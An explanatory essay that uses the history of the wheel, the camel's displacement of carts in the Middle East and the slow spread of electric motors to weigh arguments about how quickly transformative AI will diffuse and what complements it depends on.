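# The wheel without roads: how technologies depend on their surroundings, and what that implies for transformative AI

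## The argument and its terms

Technologies depend on their surroundings. A wheel is of little use without firm ground, an animal to pull the cart and enough freight to repay the cost of a road. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use this dependence to argue about what advanced AI will change, how soon, and where. Some conclude that AI will spread slowly because much of what it needs does not exist yet. Others answer that a sufficiently capable system could make do with what people already have. A few worry more about what happens after AI spreads than about the delay, because a society becomes vulnerable to the failure of anything it relies on.

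Andrew Leigh, an author and member of the Australian Parliament, gives a short version of the argument in *AI isn't reinventing the wheel* (2026), an essay for the magazine Monocle. He writes that wheels prospered only in places that suited them, and even there they needed help. In the 1700s, the streets of London and Washington were little more than dirt tracks, where carriages sank into the mud and a horse could easily outpace them. Leigh concludes that wheels need good roads. He adds that today's streets are a poor standard for judging how useful wheels once were, because people built those streets for wheels. AI, in his account, already rests on earlier "roads", among them faster chips from the games industry, large stores of labelled data and open research communities. The roads it needs to go further are reliable energy, trusted institutions, skilled workers, and rules that encourage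 use while curbing harm.

The essay is a brief piece for general readers, and it relies mostly on the comparison. Leigh does not estimate how far AI still lacks any of these things, or how much it could do without them. He also uses "roads" in two senses. Labelled data and open research were prerequisites for inventing today's AI, just as learning to grind lenses was for inventing the telescope, an example from *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Skilled workers and trusted institutions instead affect whether anyone can put AI to good use once it exists. The disputes about AI and its surroundings are mostly about use rather than invention.

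### Waiting for roads and losing them

The analogy combines two claims about use. Both concern a technology's complements, which are the other things it needs to be useful. The waiting claim is that a technology is of little use until its complements exist. The failure claim is that a technology already in use fails when its complements fail.

The carriage in the London mud illustrates the waiting claim, and the electric motor is a more modern example. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, which limited where each machine could stand. An owner who replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts gained little. Drawing on studies by Warren Devine and Paul David, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes how motors took over gradually while firms redesigned layouts, transmission and production processes around them. Leigh likewise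 writes, in an article published by the Australian Treasury (2026) in March, that early adopters of electricity saw only limited productivity gains until factories reorganised their work.

Leigh's Monocle essay also touches on the failure claim, noting that wheeled transport became less attractive when Roman roads decayed. A modern example is the hypothetical dairy farm in David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, which keeps its records of feed and past orders in software on a distant server. If the server goes down, the farmer may not know what is in the store or what to order, and could end up unable to feed the cows. A few decades ago farmers kept such records on paper. Manheim also cites a real outage at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage their dealings with customers. The short outage briefly stopped sales work across several industries.

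Someone could accept either claim and doubt the other, because they call for different evidence. Inventions that disappointed their owners until something else arrived support the waiting claim. The failure claim needs cases in which people came to rely on an invention in their lives or businesses and then lost what it depended on. The harm also differs, since a village that never gets a road misses a benefit, but one that sells its pack animals, buys carts and then loses the road is worse off than before it had carts or a road, because it can no longer move goods the old way. Manheim makes the general point that firms discard older equipment and that techniques vanish when the workers who know them leave.

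Acting on the waiting claim can also make the failure claim more pressing. A factory gains most from electricity when it has rearranged everything around it, but a power cut then stops the factory completely. Good design can weaken this connection. Manheim himself notes that modern computer networks are not fragile in this way because engineers built them to survive faults, although he thinks such planned protection covers only the faults the planners expected.

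### What the terms mean

Complements include trained mechanics, changes in the law and new floor plans. A firm can supply some of these itself. *Infrastructure* means the complements that many users share, such as roads, power grids, communication networks, laws and a trained workforce. The difference matters for delay, because a factory owner can order a new layout herself, whereas a town that wants a power grid needs money and agreement from many people. Most of what Leigh lists for AI is infrastructure. Skilled workers are a mixed case, because a firm can train some of its own.

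A *general-purpose technology* is one that many sectors use, that improves over time and that prompts further inventions. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in 1995, and their term for the last of these traits was "innovational complementarities". As *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains it, an advance in the general technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. A better motor makes it worth somebody's while to design a better machine tool. (Economists shorten the phrase to GPT, which has nothing to do with the "generative pre-trained transformer" behind the name ChatGPT.)

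*AI and the Economy* (2026) says AI has all of these traits and suggests that its indirect effects, through the inventions it makes possible, may be substantially larger than its immediate productivity gains. Breadth of use and steady improvement are fairly easy to observe. The case for innovational complementarities relies more on expectation, since many of the inventions that AI might prompt in medicine, transport or education have not yet been made.

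*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and countries, as distinct from its invention and from its deployment, which means putting it into service where people can reach it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, emphasize that a company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. In September 2025 they gave the example of the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. That figure is old by the standards of the field, but the distinction does not depend on it.

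*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition concerns effects, a system could outperform people on every test and still not qualify if little changed outside the laboratory. The effects of the industrial revolution also depended partly on complementary changes. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* recounts that the mechanisation of established trades went together with the growth of factories, engineering, transport and commerce, and that the gains came later than the first machines and reached workers unequally. An article from the International Monetary Fund (2025) gives the example of weavers, whose wages rose at first because the trade needed more of them, then collapsed once power looms took over weaving.

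### Why general-purpose technologies wait

The definition partly explains this. A general-purpose technology needs a different set of complements in each sector it enters, while a narrow invention needs only one set. Some of these complements are themselves inventions, or ways of working that nobody has thought of yet. For example, factory owners who used steam power had no reason to work out the floor plan that suits electric motors.

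Suppliers of the complements may also wait for demand, while the people who would create that demand wait for the complements. Suppose that each of forty farmers could buy a cart for 10 coins, and that a cart saves its owner 15 coins if there is a road and nothing if there is none. A road costs 120 coins, and its builder would charge each cart 4. If the road is built and all forty farmers buy carts, each farmer gains 1 coin and the builder gains 40. But if the farmers expect no road, they don't buy carts, and without carts nobody builds a road. Either outcome can last, and the quality of the cart doesn't affect which one the village gets. *Deep learning, deep change* (2018), a study of how AI developed as a general-purpose technology, describes the same risk as one of coordination failure. Rapid change makes the technology's course hard to predict, so potential adopters and the suppliers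 of skills, infrastructure and standards all wait, and the inventions that would have followed come late or never.

Even where nobody is stuck in this way, the costs tend to come before the benefits. Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg modelled this sequence formally in 1998, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in 2021 how it distorts the statistics. Much of what a firm builds while it adapts is intangible, such as new procedures and trained staff, and official output figures largely omit it. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity during the years of investment and overstates it later, when the uncounted investment pays off.

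Computers followed roughly this course. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reviews research finding that the large spending on information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only alongside reorganised workflows, new skills and more decentralised decisions. The paper also mentions a smaller-scale finding about AI, in which the missing complement is time to learn. When managers demand more output from staff with AI tools but give them no time to learn the tools, the demand undermines the gains it is meant to produce.

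This wait is not inevitable, because a technology's complements sometimes exist before it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the dial-up internet of the 1990s, which a household could not use until it had a computer, then an expensive purchase. Chatbots reached people through devices and connections they already had. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they doubt that it did more, because people and organisations still need time to change their habits and procedures. One of the main disagreements among writers about AI is how much of the usual delay disappears when the equipment is already in place.

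### Three questions and four positions

Those writers use the argument from complements to answer three questions:

- Can an AI system be deployed at all in a given place, with the power, data, staff and rules that the place has?
- If it can, how fast will it spread?
- Do its effects hold up in different environments, so that a system that works well in a Californian software company would also work well in a rural hospital, or in the same company during a power cut?

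The waiting claim most directly concerns deployment and speed. The failure claim concerns what happens to the effects when the environment changes. Answering one question can leave the others open. For example, a tool might spread quickly among firms that keep digital records but never reach the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly address speed. They argue that AI's effects will be gradual, even if the systems improve rapidly, because those effects depend on complements that take time to develop.

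Others hold that sufficiently capable AI could use existing infrastructure or build its own. This argument is mainly about deployment, and it implies that AI would diffuse quickly. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's report *Situational Awareness* (2024) popularised the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over a person's job using the tools and procedures already there. Barnett and colleagues expect AI that fully replaces human labour. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel blames the modest use of AI at the time on missing capabilities. He thinks that truly human-like systems would diffuse very quickly, and he quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy at once. A comment under the essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications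 for AI* attributes the disagreement to a choice of comparison, since people who think of AI as a new technology will expect its integration to take decades, while those who think of it as a capable immigrant will expect years.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that the scarcest input limits what extra intelligence can achieve, so it adds little where materials, money or political agreement are in short supply. This bears mainly on whether effects hold up in different environments, because it implies that gains in software will not carry over easily to factories or city water systems.

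Manheim considers the same question over time. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The hypothesis concerns technology in general, and he mentions AI only in passing.

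## What the history of the wheel shows

People who had both wheels and roads did not always use carts. The people of Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztec and Maya civilisations in what is now Mexico and Central America, had both but no carts. People in the Middle East used carts for thousands of years and then gave them up. Neither case fits the simple version of the analogy, in which wheels go unused until there are roads and then spread.

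### Wheels without carts

For decades most archaeologists accepted Stuart Piggott's view that wheeled vehicles first appeared in Mesopotamia around 2900 BC, which he based on picture signs on clay tablets from Uruk. Richard Bulliet, an emeritus professor of history at Columbia University, puts the origin earlier and further north. According to Aramco World's *Why Reinvent the Wheel?*, he relies on radiocarbon dates that place wheels in the Carpathian Mountains around 3600 BC. His earliest wheeled object is a bull figurine from western Ukraine, made between 3950 and 3650 BC. Fragments of cart-sized wheels from southern Germany and Slovenia are about as old. Leigh's Monocle essay also starts in the Carpathians, with copper miners who built carts to haul ore. A mine suits a first cart because the load is heavy and the route is short and always the same.

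Mesoamerican craftsmen also put wheels on small figures, but nobody there built carts. Luke Drago makes this point in *Technocalvinism*, drawing on a popular summary of the archaeology. The Maya built raised limestone causeways surfaced with natural lime cement, often ten to twelve feet wide. The longest at Coba, in Yucatán, runs almost straight for more than sixty miles. Archaeologists have found what may be stone rollers used to compact the roadbed. People in some places therefore knew of the wheel and had a surface that carts could have used, so a lack of roads alone cannot explain why they built none.

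A common explanation is that Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull a cart. How much this matters depends on the animal. Colin Adams's *Quantifying Egyptian Evidence for Transport* (2007) reproduces estimates by B. Cotterell and J. Kamminga of what working animals can carry and pull. The last column is simple division.

| Animal | Load on its back (kg) | Load in a cart (kg) | Gain from the cart |
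|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100–120 | 680 | about 6 times |
| Camel | 230 | 1,000 | about 4 times |
| Donkey | 80–100 | 170 | about 2 times |

Drago rejects the explanation, arguing that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows and that the Aztecs already used slaves to move goods. He adds that the Incas, further south, had llamas but put loads on their backs, and he includes a picture of a llama pulling a cart. The wheelbarrow argument is a good one, since Bulliet says in an interview with Castro and Yazdani (2023), *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, that wheelbarrows provided most of the wheeled transport in China. The llama is weaker evidence. It is smaller than a donkey, which itself gains little from a cart, so the Incas might not have gained much by harnessing llamas even if they could.

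Terrain probably partly explains the absence of carts in the Andes. Leigh also gives it as the reason in Papua New Guinea, where carts offered little advantage over porters in mountains and jungle. Terrain does much less to explain why there were no carts on a straight causeway across flat Yucatán.

Relying on porters limits how much freight there is. Bulliet imagines a porter who walks a thousand miles at 20 miles a day, carrying 60 pounds and eating about two and a half pounds of bread a day. Over the 50 days he eats about 125 pounds, so each man with goods needs two more who carry only food, and those two must eat too. Buying food on the way is possible but expensive. Bulliet concludes that in regions without pack animals, long-distance trade by land must have been mostly in small quantities of precious goods, while bulk goods went by water. A lack of animals could therefore hold back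 the cart indirectly, since a trade in pearls and spices gives nobody a reason to build one. The argument doesn't cover short trips, though. The causeway builders moved heavy stone, and a handcart would have helped them much as it helped the miners.

Drago thinks societies simply choose different solutions. According to his source, Mesoamerica also had no potter's wheel, which supports his view because a potter's wheel needs no road, animal or level ground. But he gives no evidence that anybody in Mesoamerica considered carts and rejected them, and without it, "choice" is mostly a label for whatever the other explanations don't cover. The lack of draught animals is still the best explanation for why Mesoamericans didn't use carts for long hauls, but the lack of handcarts is harder to explain.

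Leigh lists several causes together for sub-Saharan Africa: dense forest, river routes, human porters and few large draught animals. Bulliet likewise groups equatorial Africa with most of the pre-Columbian Americas as places that never acquired pack animals. Neither gives figures, and a short list of causes can't fully account for such a large region. Further north, Bulliet (1973) points out in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, the ancient inhabitants of the Sahara drove carts without roads.

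### How the Middle East gave up carts

Carts, wagons and chariots were common in the ancient Middle East, but they almost entirely disappeared over the first four or five centuries AD. Bulliet first suspected this in 1967, when he realised that in years of studying classical Arabic he had never come across a mention of a wheeled vehicle, as he recalls in *Camels and Deserts* (2012). The French traveller Volney, who visited Syria in the 1780s, did not see a single cart there. Potters in the region still used wheels and huge waterwheels still turned in Syria, so the cause was probably something about transport.

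Bulliet's explanation is that pack camels were cheaper. Nobody in the region had a good harness for hitching a camel to a wagon, so merchants loaded goods, usually 300 to 500 pounds, on its back. A camel was no faster than an ox-cart, but it ate desert plants that were otherwise useless, its saddle needed little wood in a region short of timber, and nomads bred and looked after it. It was also much more efficient than other pack animals. Bulliet told Castro and Yazdani that moving a ton of goods the thousand miles from Baghdad to Nishapur would take about 16 donkeys and four drivers, before counting fodder, or six camels and one handler.

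To estimate the saving over wagons, Bulliet uses an edict that the emperor Diocletian issued in 301 to cap prices across the Roman Empire. It allowed a carrier to charge 20 denarii a mile for a wagonload of 1,200 Roman pounds, and 8 denarii a mile for a load of 600 pounds. One English translation describes the smaller load as another wagonload, but historians usually read it as a camel's load, and Bulliet's figure requires that reading. The cost of moving 100 pounds for one mile is then:

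- by wagon, 20 ÷ 12 = 1.67 denarii
- by camel, 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 denarii

Since 1.33 is 80 percent of 1.67, the camel is 20 percent cheaper.

The result depends heavily on how much a camel carried. If the same 8 denarii bought only 480 pounds, the camel and the wagon would cost the same per pound. At 400 pounds, the camel would be 20 percent more expensive. The edict's price for firewood assumes a camel load of 400 pounds, though firewood is bulky. Loads in Egypt also seem to have been lighter. In the customs documents that Adams tabulates, 33 of 35 camels carried six artabas, a measure of grain. That is 150 kilograms, or about 465 Roman pounds, at the rate he uses for river ships of about 25 kilograms an artaba. But the 230 kilograms in the table above is about 700 Roman pounds, so a camel could certainly carry 600. The edict's prices were also legal maximums, and carriers may have charged less.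 A saving of about 20 percent is plausible, but it is an estimate from two lines of one document.

The saving, whatever its size, does not explain the timing. Bulliet saw no reason to think that camels had become much more efficient in Roman times, so he needed another explanation for why they replaced carts then, rather than a thousand years earlier or later. He attributed the timing mostly to military power. For centuries the empires kept camel-breeding nomads behind fortified frontiers, while merchants from the settled lands ran the caravan trade. The nomads then developed a better saddle for fighting and replaced the bow with a long lance, which made use of a camel rider's height. They gained control of the desert routes and gradually moved in among the farmers. Farmers with goods to haul gave up their expensive wagons and rented camels from the nomads nearby. Eventually wagon-making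 disappeared. The Arab conquests later spread camel breeding to places such as Egypt and Spain, where carts disappeared as well.

Camels depended on complements too. They take six years to mature, so in Bulliet's view they can compete with other animals only where grazing is free and nomads are there to herd them, or where the climate is too harsh for other animals. Attempts to introduce them in Texas, Poland, Java, Peru, Cuba and many other places all eventually failed. Bulliet cites a 1985 study of camel transport in Pakistan by Alan Heston and colleagues, in which the owner of a rented camel took in 12,000 rupees a year, spent nothing on feed and kept 10,400. Heston and colleagues conjectured that camels could not compete in traditional work such as crushing sugar cane if their owners had to buy feed. The cart therefore lost to the camel where the camel's complements, the desert and its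 herders, were already in place.

### Whether the roads or the carts went first

Bulliet argues that people build roads for wheels, and that in the Middle East the decline of the roads accompanied the decline of the cart without causing it. Leigh's remark about decaying Roman roads implies instead that the roads went first and the carts followed. The Middle East is dry, so a cart can cross unpaved ground for most of the year. Turks drove carts across the Central Asian steppe without roads, and American pioneers crossed a continent in wagons. In a passage of *The Camel and the Wheel* that the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2021) reproduces, Bulliet adds that camels, donkeys and walkers do not need paved roads, and that in a dry climate dirt is more comfortable to walk on. Once the carts had gone, the people who used the routes had little reason to maintain the paving.

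The places that kept their carts are better evidence for Bulliet's view than the general point about dry ground. Ox-carts survived into the twentieth century in northern Turkey and on the Caspian coast of Iran, where herders could not breed camels or where Islam arrived late. Wagons also survived in much of Central Asia, where people had a more efficient harness and bred camels less intensively. In these examples the survival of carts tracks the use of camels, and the state of the roads does not seem to matter. But this is Bulliet's own comparison, and it is loose. A stricter test would date the last road repairs and the last carts in each province, which his essay does not do.

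Leigh may still be right about Europe, because roads matter more to carts in wet countries than in dry ones. Bulliet himself says that rain regularly turned even the best unpaved European roads to mud, as it did in Leigh's examples of London and Washington.

After carts disappeared, people built streets with steps, right-angle turns and stretches only two feet wide, which made it harder to bring carts back. Villagers could buy only what they could carry home or, for a few, load on a donkey. Bulliet hypothesizes that this left a wider gap between the possessions of villagers and townspeople than in Europe or China. He also says that the region missed the growth in market networks that followed from Europe's better carriages in the sixteenth century and eventually led to railways. Camels were cheaper for a farmer in the year 400, but relying on them may have left the region poorer a thousand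 years later.

### When a road pays

An example with invented figures shows how roads, carts and freight depend on one another. Suppose that pack animals move goods for 10 coins per ton-mile, meaning one ton carried one mile. A cart on a good road does it for 6. Building and maintaining the road costs 2,000 coins a year for each mile. Every ton that goes by cart saves 4 coins a mile, so the road pays only if

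4 × tons per year > 2,000,

that is, if more than 500 tons a year pass along it. A road that carries 300 tons saves 1,200 coins a mile and loses money. One that carries 800 tons saves 3,200 and pays.

Traffic, however, depends on price. Suppose that merchants send only 200 tons at 10 coins, because grain and timber are not worth moving at that cost, but would send 700 at 9 coins or less. With 700 tons, a toll of 2.86 coins a ton-mile would recover the full cost of the road. Shipping would then cost 8.86 coins, and the merchants would be better off too. But a toll based on the present 200 tons would have to be 10 coins, on top of the 6 for the cart. Nobody would pay 16 coins when pack animals cost 10, so the result is the same deadlock as with the forty farmers and their carts.

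A government can end this deadlock by building the road for some other purpose, such as moving an army, after which merchants can use it cheaply. The historian Peter Brunt, whom Adams quotes, thought examples of Romans hauling bulky goods overland only proved what governments could do "regardless of cost, for defence, prestige or piety". But cart owners can use a road whatever the government's reason for paying for it.

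The same figures can describe the Middle East. If camels cut the cost of pack transport from 10 coins to 8, each ton on the road saves only 2 coins, and the road needs 1,000 tons a year to pay for itself instead of 500. A road carrying 700 tons a year stops paying for itself, although the road and the carts are as good as before. If pack transport costs 6 coins or less, no amount of traffic justifies the road. Dry ground also weakens the case for a road, because carts can run without one. If a cart can cross bare dirt for 7 coins, paving saves 1 coin a ton-mile and needs 2,000 tons a year to pay for itself. This is roughly Bulliet's picture of the steppe.

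In the Maya region, by contrast, causeways already existed, so the cost of building them was no obstacle to using carts. But if people had to pull the carts themselves, a cart may have cost about as much to run as a team of porters, and the causeways would then have given carts little advantage. Nobody can check this without knowing what Maya porters and carts would have cost.

### Whether societies converge on the same technologies

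The wheel also comes up in a dispute about how much control people have over technology. Barnett and colleagues, who write for the company Mechanize, support their claim that full automation of work is inevitable by arguing that isolated societies arrive at the same inventions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, they write, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, the number zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

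Drago answers with the Aztec wheel. He says that if the cart was the efficient solution, then either societies have some choice about what to develop, or they do not always develop the best technology. He also objects to the possible reply that every society gets the cart in the end. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, but the spread of an invention from elsewhere is no evidence that the Aztecs would have developed it themselves. He adds that a theory that allows unlimited time cannot be proved wrong.

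Drago is right that the wheel is a bad example for Mechanize, but that doesn't mean the Aztecs were free to choose. Barnett and colleagues already allow for local circumstances, noting that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia and on bamboo in China. They could likewise say that the Aztecs had no oxen. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one that societies converge only where their surroundings are alike. Anyone who uses convergence to predict the future then has to say beforehand which differences matter.

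The history of the Middle East partly supports both sides. Farmers and merchants across a huge area switched to camels without anybody planning it, as one would expect if economic incentives drove the change. But the same incentive had apparently existed for centuries and had little effect until nomads gained military power. Neighbouring regions that knew about both camels and carts also ended up with different transport, and the differences lasted more than a thousand years. All of these regions faced economic pressure, but it did not lead them all to the same outcome or determine when change would happen.

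*No True Scotland*, by Matthijs Maas (writing as criticalmaas), finds that none of the usual reasons for excluding ancient societies as guides to modern ones draws a clear line. Someone who believes that technology follows a fixed path could use these reasons to dismiss ancient evidence. If a civilisation must have monuments, roads and a standing army to count as "real", then it is circular to conclude that all civilisations have them. Another approach counts only the societies that led towards the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about whether its main cause was coal, population, printing or something else, and each answer picks out different societies. Maas would admit ancient cases and then argue about how much weight they deserve. He accepts that recent societies can teach us more because they resemble ours more, but slower periods have the advantage that the effects of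 one invention have time to appear before the next one arrives.

If the wheel counts as evidence, its weight depends on the question. It is good evidence that an invention's usefulness varies with its surroundings, including rival technologies as well as roads and animals, but poor evidence about speed. Carts took four or five centuries to disappear from the Middle East, in an economy where goods moved at walking pace, so we can't infer a rate for software from them. The wheel's history also suggests caution about naming the missing complement in advance. Leigh names roads, but the Maya had roads and still didn't use wheeled transport. If Bulliet is right, the shift away from carts in the Middle East began with a camel saddle.

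Trucks provide a small modern example of a technology that lost something it depended on. During the Second World War, a shortage of tyres often forced the Arabian American Oil Company to use camels instead. This was possible because the region still had camels and people who knew how to work with them. By 1973, when Bulliet told the story, Bedouins kept trucks outside their tents, and the world's camel population was falling fast.

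## The view that AI must wait for its complements

Writers who expect AI's effects to take decades usually reason from electricity and the computer, because the history of the wheel is no guide to how fast AI will change society. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people kept control of them. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and decide its own future. Their median forecast is that AI's effects will take decades, and they don't attach probabilities to it.

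### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion may go further and require changes to organisations, laws and norms. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, set out roughly this scheme:

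| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | Reliability lags behind capability, and some lessons come only from use |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and safety matters |
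| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but Johan Chu and James Evans found, from more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. AI researchers themselves neglected neural networks for decades. Of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe, this limit on invention matters least to their argument. They hold that their forecast would stand even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use.

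Innovation is slow where mistakes do serious damage. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better at chess than any person after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop: better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, and those trips supply better data for the next version. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of testing. By this reasoning, AI should improve fastest at work that a computer can simulate or check easily, and slowest at work where a failed attempt hurts someone.

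Most workplaces are harder for AI to learn from than chess is. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each sector and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules also prevent developers from using some of the data. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires trials on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let the number of such trials grow quickly.

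Test scores can hide this gap. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A newer example is Google's claim in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in their newsletter that, by Google's own account, the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google released neither the prompt nor the code, and because students often write toy operating systems as coursework, outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had reproduced from existing ones. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

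Adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. In August 2024, two in five American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. AI companies have started to help customers adopt it. In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology described how OpenAI's engineers worked with John Deere, the tractor maker, and directly with farmers on tasks such as recommending pesticide applications. OpenAI would have little reason to send engineers if better models alone were enough.

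Individual habits change fairly predictably, but reforms that need many parties to agree are less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of keeping it are plain. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who assume advanced AI will dissolve human institutions.

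AI could also speed up a task without changing much else. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that the tasks AI takes over are seldom the ones holding up the work, because earlier technologies have already made those tasks cheap. In law, competition can use up the savings. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents in half the time, each may file twice as many, and the clients pay as much as before. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, a February 2026 newsletter essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Justin Curl, applies the framework to legal services.

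Radiology is their best-known case of a forecast that ignored such limits. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since within five years computers would do the job better. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades. He suspects that a job may be more than the tasks that make it up. Radiology is only one occupation, though, and a forecast without the five-year deadline could still come true.

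### Why safety-critical uses are slowest

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lag largely to safety, because developers find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave outside their tests.

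One example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One variable it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This variable predicted sepsis well in old records because the doctor had already made the diagnosis. But a warning is useful only before the doctor knows, when the antibiotics have not yet been prescribed.

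Since hospitals had installed the tool, the example is better evidence that they should be cautious than that they are cautious. The list of 50 uses also has another possible explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits how well anyone can predict events such as elections. If chance also limits the prediction of crime, a complex model may predict little better than a simple one, and an agency would then lose little by keeping its old model.

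Regulation adds to the delay. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in when new high-stakes uses appear, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Their forecast of slow change in these areas therefore depends partly on people following their advice. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces their view to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep supervision and other safeguards even when capable AI makes it tempting to give them up.

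### Forty years of electric motors

The main historical support for a timescale of decades comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he addressed economists puzzled that measured productivity was growing so slowly while microelectronics, fibre optics and biotechnology were advancing so fast. He answered with the history of the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, he treated both machines as "general purpose engines" around which whole economies reorganise.

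Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network account of David's paper. *The Productivity Paradox*, an online summary of the paper, reports that electricity supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery that year. The benefits did not show up in the productivity statistics until around 1920, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station.

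Those figures reflect two delays. In 1900 most factories had not yet switched to electric drive, and that alone would have hidden the gains. If electric drive had made a factory 20 percent more productive, but only 5 percent of factories had it, total productivity would have risen by 1 percent. The second delay affected factories that switched but kept their old belts and multi-story layouts. They gained little, so owners who saw little point in electricity were right about their own factories.

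The gains came when owners redesigned the factory around the production line. With its own motor, each machine could run at its own speed and be placed wherever it was needed. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners changed their hiring and training. Managers in many industries had to work out these arrangements by trial and error.

Some of the 40 years went on building power stations and replacing costly factory buildings, which an insurance company that wants to use a chatbot doesn't need to do. Firms also had to work out new procedures and retrain people, and this has a closer parallel in the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that computers and the internet also took several decades to spread through the economy, though neither needed factories to be rebuilt. David had to defend the parallel against sceptics who thought that electrification and computerisation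 had little in common. The 40 years are a reason to doubt that AI will bring results in two or three years, but they are weak evidence for any particular date.

### The productivity J-curve

Uncounted reorganisation distorts the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this distortion the "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity dips before it climbs above its starting point.

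Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten of them to redesign its processes for a year, while the other 90 carry on as before. The next year the ten return to production, and the firm makes 120 units. Value the new procedures at what they cost, which is the ten units that the ten workers would otherwise have made:

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
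|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| New procedures, valued at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Output per worker with the procedures counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by a third, from 0.90 to 1.20. Productivity did not actually fall, because the workers were also producing procedures worth 10 units, which nobody counted. The later figure overstates the technology's contribution because part of the gain comes from those procedures. If they have to earn 30 percent a year to justify the investment, 3 of the 20 extra units are the return on them, and the technology itself accounts for the remaining 17.

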